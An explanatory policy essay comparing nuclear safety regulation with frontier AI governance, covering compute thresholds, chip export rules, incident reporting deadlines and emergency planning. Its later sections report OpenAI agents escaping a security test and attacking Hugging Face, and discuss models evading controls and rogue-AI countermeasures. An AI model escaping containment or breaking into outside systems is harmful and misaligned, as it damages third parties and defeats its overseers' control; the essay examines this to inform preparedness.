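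Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026 version) grades models by what they can do, much as the NRC grades material. It calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as AI.

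But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. For the weapons case, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that work on two such projects had begun by April.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes Anthropic's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company could otherwise fall behind. This is a reasonable worry for a single company, and also a good argument for a common legal rule. Under nuclear rules, a fuel plant with five kilograms of highly enriched uranium must have a vault whether or not its competitors do.

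The state laws that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes have so far mainly required disclosure. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders can use these documents to compare companies' promises, but publishing them is much less demanding than meeting the NRC's requirement to detect a particular loss within three working days.

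### Weights that a developer gives away

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND pointed out that guarding particular copies then has no value. The last point of control is the decision to publish, and Mark and Scher applied the idea of government approval to that step, among others.

Supporters of open release argue that it makes AI safer as well as more useful. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and no small group of firms controls who gets access. Vermeer quotes a 2023 statement published by Mozilla that called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as the way to reduce harm from AI. The argument continued in the summer of 2026 with two open letters, one about the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development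 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

Competition with China is another argument against withholding model weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States. If American developers stopped publishing weights, users abroad could switch to Chinese models, as some buyers of encryption software switched to foreign suppliers.

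Opponents of openness point out that open models are easier to manipulate and that their use may go unsupervised. The developer can't fix a flaw in copies already downloaded. Vermeer thinks supporters still have to explain how openness would deal with the most serious risks and with rivals who do not share their values.

The nuclear precedent partly supports each side of the debate over publishing model weights. Under the Atoms for Peace program, which began in 1953, the United States spread nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use. Vermeer writes that this probably accelerated the spread of weapons but also produced many of the most important parts of today's nonproliferation system. Countries accepted controls partly in return for access, whereas people who download published weights make no such promise to the developer.

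Much of the disagreement is about what a particular release would add. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another one protects hardly anybody. If the model would be the first that could help an amateur cause a catastrophe, publishing it is a serious and permanent risk. Between these cases, a delay has some value because it gives organizations with weak defenses time to improve them. A developer that is unsure can first offer access over the internet while keeping the weights private, watch how people use the model, and restrict or withdraw it if problems appear.

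## Rules that attach to the computation rather than the building

A government can't restrict the release of a dangerous model unless it knows the model exists, and it needs to know before training ends, because a developer can publish the weights that same day. Looking at buildings doesn't help much, because a hall of AI chips looks the same from outside whether the chips are training a frontier model or choosing which advertisements to show. Several governments have therefore written rules for the workload, with compute thresholds that apply wherever the chips are.

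Governments count FLOP because they can't measure a model's danger in advance. As Belfield explains, people often learn what a model can do only after training or release, and by then someone may have stolen it. The amount of computing is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer knows it before training starts. Only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, so a high threshold exempts nearly everyone else.

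The duties Belfield attaches to the threshold would grow stricter as models improve. Before training, the developer would notify the government and, as the rules tighten, might have to submit an argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the safety case for a nuclear plant. During training, the largest data centers would report to auditors on how customers use their chips. Before release, outside testers would examine the model, and eventually a regulator would decide whether it could be released.

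### The thresholds in law

| Law | Training computation | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027 |
| European Union's AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | August 2, 2025 |

California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run toward its compute threshold. Its law also covers a developer who has started a run and intends to pass the threshold, so the duties apply before the run ends. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

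New York's legislature first passed RAISE in June 2025 with a different test, which included a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the legislature amended it in early 2026. In Europe, a developer has two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise.

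California and the EU both provide for revising their compute thresholds. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold without new legislation.

### One cluster, inside and outside the rule

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs

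100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At about 3.46 × 10^24 FLOP per day, a training run on this cluster passes the European threshold on day 3 and the American one on day 29. After 100 days it has reached about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same cluster could do something else with those 100 days.

| Use of the cluster for 100 days | Total FLOP | Most FLOP spent on training one model | Above 10^26? |
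|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Five separate models, 20 days each | 3.5 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Answering customers' questions | 3.5 × 10^26 | None | No |

The neighbors would hear the same fans in all three cases, and the power bill would be about the same. Only the first use brings the developer under the American laws. (The five smaller models would each be well over the European threshold.)

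If the developer spreads the 100-day run evenly over four sites with 25,000 chips each, each site performs about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who counted by site would find four computations below the 10^26 threshold and miss a model trained with more than three times that amount. Counting by model, as California does, gives the correct total.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both kinds of count. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and on any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 FLOP per second at full speed. The cluster in the example is exactly at the cluster threshold, and each of the four smaller sites has a quarter of that capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

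### Training across distant sites

Splitting a training run across four sites requires fast connections between them. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and pool their proposed corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections takes up two terabytes. If a step takes 20 seconds, each site needs a connection of at least about 800 gigabits per second to keep up.

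Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this bandwidth requirement in *DiLoCo* (2023) by letting eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The groups communicated 500 times less than usual, and the resulting model was about as good. With one exchange every 500 steps, the trillion-parameter example would need only about 1.6 gigabits per second, which a commercial internet line can carry. The experiment used tiny models, so it didn't show that the method works at the frontier.

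In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the public internet. It used up to 14 groups of eight chips on three continents and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. A common estimate of training computation is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/1,700 of the American threshold.

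Large developers have private fiber, so they have less need to conserve bandwidth. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that both could work on the same training job. All these figures are at least a year old, so they are best read as a minimum for what developers can do now. A frontier run over four distant sites is realistic for a company that controls the cables between them. The evidence that scattered volunteers could do the same is much weaker.

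A developer who followed the draft standard for RAND's level 5 would probably have to keep each run in one building, so a count by site would be accurate.

### Identifying the customer

Counting the computation used for each model depends on what the developer reports. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can provide a second record, because to bill customers it has to track how many chips each one uses and for how long.

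That is enough to calculate an upper limit. Even at full speed, one chip from the example would need 10^11 seconds to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is about 28 million chip-hours. A provider could report every customer who passes that total, and it would not need to look at the customer's code or data. Each of the four sites would pass the total on day 47, although its actual share of the run never reaches 10^26 FLOP. If four different companies owned the sites, the regulator would get four reports about one customer and could add them up.

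This works only if the four reports carry the same name. A developer could rent through subsidiaries or front companies, and the provider would have to find out who owns them, as banks do under the "know your customer" rules that Brad Smith cited. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models. It hadn't finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

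### Chips in one country, customers in another

American export law went through a similar change in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. But according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese developer in Shanghai could therefore use chips in Malaysia that no one could have shipped to it without a license.

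BIS gradually stopped basing its chip licensing rules on destination alone. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go somewhere else. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS restated this in May 2026, after the withdrawal of another rule left some doubt. In January 2026, BIS also began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including customer identification and safeguards on remote access.

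BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center, "wherever located", that gives a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The requirement continues after the sale. If a data center in Singapore buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, a license is required at that point. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get one.

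"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the chips in the worked example reach their speed with 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and 750 of them, less than 1% of the cluster, reach the limit. At 40% use, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the export rule applies to far smaller operations than the California law does.

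The rule also deals with the four-site problem. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 700 chips in each of ten connected buildings. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and connected them with its own software might still avoid it. Methods like DiLoCo make this a plausible, though awkward, way to train a mid-sized model.

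Part of the rule depends on what the chips are used for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. So one Chinese company might not need a license to rent 10,000 chips for recommending shoes, while another needs one to rent 1,000 chips for training a language model.

BIS also kept some geographic controls. The rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The new controls apply to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so they don't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The rule also formally withdraws a never-enforced Biden-era regulation that would have put some model weights under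 export control. A company may now need a license to rent out a thousand chips in cases where it would not need one to send the finished model abroad.

The agency said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions (BIS (2026)). Operators have to investigate who ultimately owns their customers. It is too early to tell whether the rule achieves its purpose. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

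### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As described so far, none would license data centers or regulate where they are built.

| Proposal | What the duties attach to | Who tests the models |
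|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model, which needs approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers and their models, including models used only inside the company | Government staff working inside the developer |

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to its summary, the bill would also replace differing state laws with uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would leave stronger state laws in force and set no binding federal safety standards.

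Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, is the closest of the three to reactor licensing because it would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The permission requirement is the only similarity, since the Act has no equivalent to what a reactor applicant must show about the surrounding population.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still drafting the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes planned civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the "inputs" to their development. Computing power is the most obvious input, so limiting inputs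 would control the computation itself. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for the cluster in the worked example to finish five 100-day training runs.

A licensing law would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval scheme with proper procedures even if some of the material counted as speech. They worry more that ordinary federal rulemaking may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

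### What a count of operations misses

A fixed threshold eventually covers models it doesn't need to and misses some that it should cover. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and runs of 2 × 10^29 could be possible by 2030. That would be 2,000 times the American threshold, which by then would cover many models far behind the frontier. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^25 in two years and fall outside the American rules, though it would be no less dangerous.

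Raising the threshold solves the first problem but worsens the second. A revenue test like California's spares small companies, but it doesn't catch a small dangerous model. The EU has a better partial answer. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities justify it, although someone has to test models below the threshold, at least occasionally.

Capability also comes from inference. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer or run thousands of copies on parts of one problem, and a training threshold excludes this computation. In the worked example, a cluster that spends 100 days answering customers' questions does as much arithmetic as the training run, and most of the harm might happen during that use. Testers can partly account for the added capability by giving a model a generous computing budget before its release. The November chip rule avoids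 the problem because it limits available computing power whether customers use it for training or for running models.

Distillation is harder to handle, because a model trained on another model's answers can acquire much of the original's ability with a small fraction of the computation. New York's 2025 version of RAISE tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. A regulator might struggle to prove where a model's training data came from, especially if the developer collected the answers in secret. Testing what the distilled model can do is more reliable, but it only helps if the regulator knows the model exists.

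Cloud providers see little of what their customers run. Chip-hours and network traffic may suggest training, since training tends to keep many chips busy at a steady rate, while the work of answering users rises and falls with the time of day. But a customer can disguise the pattern, and a large inference service could pass 28 million chip-hours without training anything. The provider could learn more by reading the customer's code and data, but that would expose medical records, trade secrets and private conversations to the provider and perhaps the government.

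An auditor can check whether a chip is in use without learning anything about the work it is doing. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that should be idle but doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. If a developer secretly uses 10% of the chips it has declared idle, and the auditor tests 50 of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one busy chip is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The method is much less useful when every chip in a cluster is legitimately busy, as is usually the case in frontier clusters.

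Rules that attach to the computation reduce privacy, though how much depends on their design. Competitors could learn something from a leaked report that a named company used 30 million chip-hours, but the report would reveal nothing about the company's patients or users. Regulators could reasonably start with such totals and look more closely only when they don't match what the developer has reported.

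### Licensing the building to enforce the rule

A license on the facility can help a government enforce duties that follow the workload, because a developer that ignores a compute threshold still needs chips and electricity, and the data center's operator can cut off both. This was the core of Smith's case in 2023. Belfield makes a related argument that, because chips are scarce, governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of them only if those companies submit to oversight. A developer would be less willing to risk its supply of chips than to risk a fine.

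A facility license may also raise fewer constitutional problems. Mark and Scher note that the First Amendment does not cover hardware, and that its coverage of software is unclear. An order to keep records of chip use or to disconnect machines is therefore probably easier to defend in court than an order not to publish a model. A court might still scrutinize an order about hardware more closely if its obvious purpose were to stop publication.

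Such a license would need conditions very different from those in Part 100. The operator would have to record chip-hours by customer, find out who owns each large customer, refuse big training jobs that lack the notice or approval the law requires, and be able to stop a job when ordered to. Inspectors would check the records against the machines.

The compute threshold could determine how many chips an operator may have before needing a license. At 40% use, one chip from the worked example performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so about 7,900 chips can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. Requiring a license above that number would cover every operator able to complete such a run alone within a year. The count would have to include all of an operator's sites, for the same reason that the NRC may combine the nuclear material one company holds at neighboring plants. The number would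 have to fall as chips get faster.

This arrangement is weakest where the developer owns the cluster. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so it would be keeping the operator's records on its own training. The license would still let the regulator audit those records and order the licensee to stop, but the regulator would have no independent records from a separate cloud company. For developers that own their clusters, electricity bills and chip makers' sales records are probably the best outside check on how much computing they have.

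## Emergency planning when there is no zone

A regulator with the power to stop a training run still has to learn that something has gone wrong. A reactor's emergency plan covers notifying the regulator, as well as the warnings and protective actions that follow. An AI developer could plan for most of this too, but it has no map showing whom to warn.

### The first sign of trouble

OpenAI's models broke out of a security test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which seems to have raised the alarm itself. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the break-in to local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

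In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Xinhua's summary of the filing, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI's published report says the company detected the behavior, so the order of events is in dispute.

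If the complaint is right, the warning came from those affected rather than from the source, as it did when Swedish monitors picked up Chernobyl's fallout. A developer can watch its model's outgoing traffic, so it is much better placed than the victims to notice that the model has left a test.

Other harms might first appear in places with no visible link to an AI model. For example, a hospital's security staff might find an intruder in its computer network, or a doctor might see several patients with the same strange pneumonia. The developer could search its logs for the customer responsible, but only if somebody thought to ask and the customer had used the developer's own service.

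### What counts as an emergency

The NRC's emergency classes depend mainly on the condition of the plant, so an operator can declare an emergency before anyone outside is hurt. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" much more by its outcome. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the term includes death or injury from misused weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a rogue model that materially increases such a risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

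Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the July attack fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody was injured, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. By the injury tests alone, the Three Mile Island accident would not have met the threshold either.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have covered a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

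A scale closer to the NRC's would be based on the state of the developer's controls. The scale below illustrates how an AI version might work, though no government uses it.

| Level | What has happened | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model tried to get around a control and failed | The developer investigates and keeps a record |
| 2 | One control failed, but others held | The developer stops the test and tells the regulator |
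| 3 | A model reached outside systems, or someone copied the weights | The developer also warns the organizations at risk |
| 4 | Serious harm is under way, or copies are running that the developer can't stop | Governments coordinate the response |

On this scale the July attack was at level 3 as soon as the models reached Hugging Face. The levels would be harder to apply than a reactor's, because a plant has gauges with fixed alarm points, while a developer often has to read thousands of pages of logs to tell whether a model was evading a control or making a mistake.

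### Reporting deadlines

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets the deadlines in days. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
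| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

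Reporting deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors badly gets more time. The deadlines are also long compared with the time an attack takes. At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's hardest test network 23 times in a row in 15 days. By comparison, a nuclear plant's operator has half an hour to classify an emergency and notify the authorities.

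Fifteen days is a reasonable time to report an incident if the purpose is to learn from it. But the legislature also wanted timely reports to let the government monitor, assess and respond to threats, according to the bill's findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates emergency planning around Diablo Canyon, the state's last operating nuclear plant. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a reporting portal open to the public as well as developers, so a company in Hugging Face's position could file a report itself. Large developers also use the portal, normally every three months, to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

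An incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require the report to say who else might be in danger. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies, but it has no duty under this part of the law to warn possible victims. In the 24-hour cases, the developer has to choose a suitable authority "with jurisdiction", which could be difficult if the victims are in ten countries.

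Nobody outside government can say how many reports California has received, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The best public figures come from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but this is harder to judge without descriptions of them all, which the attorney general accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide.

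*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also counts the triage of incident reports among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. A wider definition of reportable incidents would give the government more information but make triage harder, since one developer's 80 incidents could become hundreds of reports a year across the industry.

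The lawsuit relies on California's law on unfair business practices, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, and on public nuisance law, not on SB 53. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. Neighbors have traditionally used nuisance law against smells, smoke and noise, but the affected community in this case is people who rely on computers connected to the internet.

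### A line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House called them "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government kept the word AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, each of which covers the channel in a single sentence that doesn't define an incident or set a deadline.

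Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American developer's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese government network. Officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American military, but a quick call could give them reason to wait for evidence. The case is plausible, since the California complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

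Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that American officials announced plans for the line before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins. This seems right, because an official who first uses the line during an attack has little reason to believe the person at the other end.

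### Protective action without evacuation

The times in this table are rough estimates of what is technically possible.

| Action | Who has to act | Time needed | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a customer | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes, once someone has found the account | The same person under another name |
| Suspend a model | The developer and any cloud companies that offer it | Minutes to hours | Copies outside their control |
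| Stop a training run or test | The developer or the data center's operator | Minutes | Anything the model has already done |
| Patch software | The software's maker, then everyone who uses it | Hours to years | Machines that nobody updates |
| Prepare public health defenses | Health agencies, hospitals and vaccine makers | Months to years in advance | People without access to them |

Suspending a popular model would also do harm. A clinic that uses it to sort urgent messages would have to sort them by hand again, perhaps with fewer staff than before. A plan for suspending a model should cover the users who can't manage without it, just as an evacuation plan provides for frail patients. For instance, a developer could keep an older, less capable model ready to take over.

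Governments have limited power to order a suspension. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California has no equivalent yet. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their own models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The protocols matter just as much as the authority, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations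 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

Patching involves far more people. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and that every infected organization in the health service was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

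Automatic updates can be much faster. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A good fix could spread just as quickly, but hospitals and banks like to test updates before installing them because a faulty one can cause this kind of disruption.

Public health defenses take the longest to put in place. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine. If each round of infection takes five days, an epidemic can go through more than 60 rounds in that time. Mask stockpiles, early detection systems and standby vaccine factories therefore have to exist before anyone misuses a model.

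### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of emergency planning for people who don't live near each other. In April 2026 Anthropic decided the model was too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software first. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

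Anthropic chose the organizations for the software they maintained. An engineer at one of them could have the model search a program for flaws, check what it found, write a fix and release it. Hospitals in Leeds and Lima that ran the program would get the same fix, even if neither had heard of Glasswing.

The program gave defenders a head start. Suppose a software maker needs 30 days to fix a flaw, and after that half of the remaining machines install the fix every 20 days. The share of machines still exposed after t days is then

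0.5^((t − 30)/20)

| Head start | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% |
| 60 days | 35% |
| 90 days | 13% |
| 120 days | 4% |
| 210 days | 0.2% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how time can reduce the risk to software as distance reduces the risk around a reactor. Real results would be worse at the bottom of the table, because some machines never get updates. Attackers also learn from the fix where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it may be in more danger than before its release.

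*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws. The jump put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, so a competitor on that trend would need about that long to catch up. But on June 9 Anthropic itself publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had a head start of only about two months against an attacker who could get past those safeguards.

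Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at *finding* flaws. This doubt somewhat weakens the case for Glasswing, whose partners mainly needed help finding them, but it hardly affects the case for holding the model back, because the clearer improvement was in turning flaws into working attacks, the skill an attacker would want. Defenders get some use from that skill too, since a working attack shows which of many suspected flaws to fix first.

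Anthropic, a private company, chose who was in the group, and no public authority reviewed the list. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could easily have been left out. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so Epoch AI's outside review was useful.

Glasswing could do little for organizations that neglect known weaknesses, such as the victims of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November. They would have benefited more from help installing updates than from a better way to find new flaws.

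### Government plans and exercises

Researchers called for government planning well before the July attack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to AI-related threats to national security, using three scenarios: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues suggested working out in advance what officials would need to know and be able to do in each case, such as knowing where the major AI data centers are and being able to shut one down quickly. For that purpose, an AI emergency plan does need a map, to be used by the people sent to turn off the machines.

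RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) called for agreed warning signs and clear rules about when a company must bring in the government. In its narrower AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to add AI to the playbooks they already use for cyber incidents.

CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies, and a second that September. The two exercises contributed to a playbook on voluntary information sharing, which CISA published in January 2025. RAND has also had participants play senior American officials during a cyber crisis with an unclear cause. Much of their response depended on who or what they thought was responsible.

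Tabletop exercises are good at revealing which participants lack each other's contact details, but they don't show whether a developer can suspend a model within an hour or whether a software maker can reach its customers at night. AI developers face nothing like the exercises that FEMA evaluates around reactors.

### Copies and the missing siren

Every action that stops a model works only if the developer or a cooperative company controls the machines it runs on, so none works on a stolen copy. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model covered only copies under the developer's control, and it is hard to see how it could have covered others.

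Vermeer looked at more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions. He concluded that the available tools might not work against a model that had already spread around the world. They would also do enormous collateral damage. Isolating and securing a model before it escapes is therefore worth far more than any plan for responding afterward.

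Warning people is easier. Suppose a regulator learns that a stolen model is attacking hospitals through a flaw in one brand of patient-records software. The software's maker knows its customers and could tell them to disconnect the system until a fix is ready. It might reach most of them within an hour, or half of its contacts might be out of date. Nobody has shown that a warning could reach all the users of a program within 15 minutes, as one should reach people near a reactor. A regulator could find out fairly cheaply by sending a test message and counting the replies.

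Epidemic planners already manage without a fixed zone. During the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in 2015, health workers vaccinated each patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that, among those vaccinated immediately, nobody fell ill with Ebola ten days or more after vaccination. The health workers had to know who had met whom, but they did not need to know where the outbreak had begun. Similarly, cyber defenders look for everyone who runs the vulnerable program, whoever the attacker is.

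The lack of a zone doesn't rule out planning, and Wasil and colleagues had good reason to look to pandemic and cybersecurity planning for examples. But contact tracing begins after someone has been infected, and many cyber warnings come after an organization has been hacked. A reactor's operator can issue a warning while the radioactive material is still inside the building. To match that, an AI developer would have to notice a failing control before the model got out, and report it the same day.
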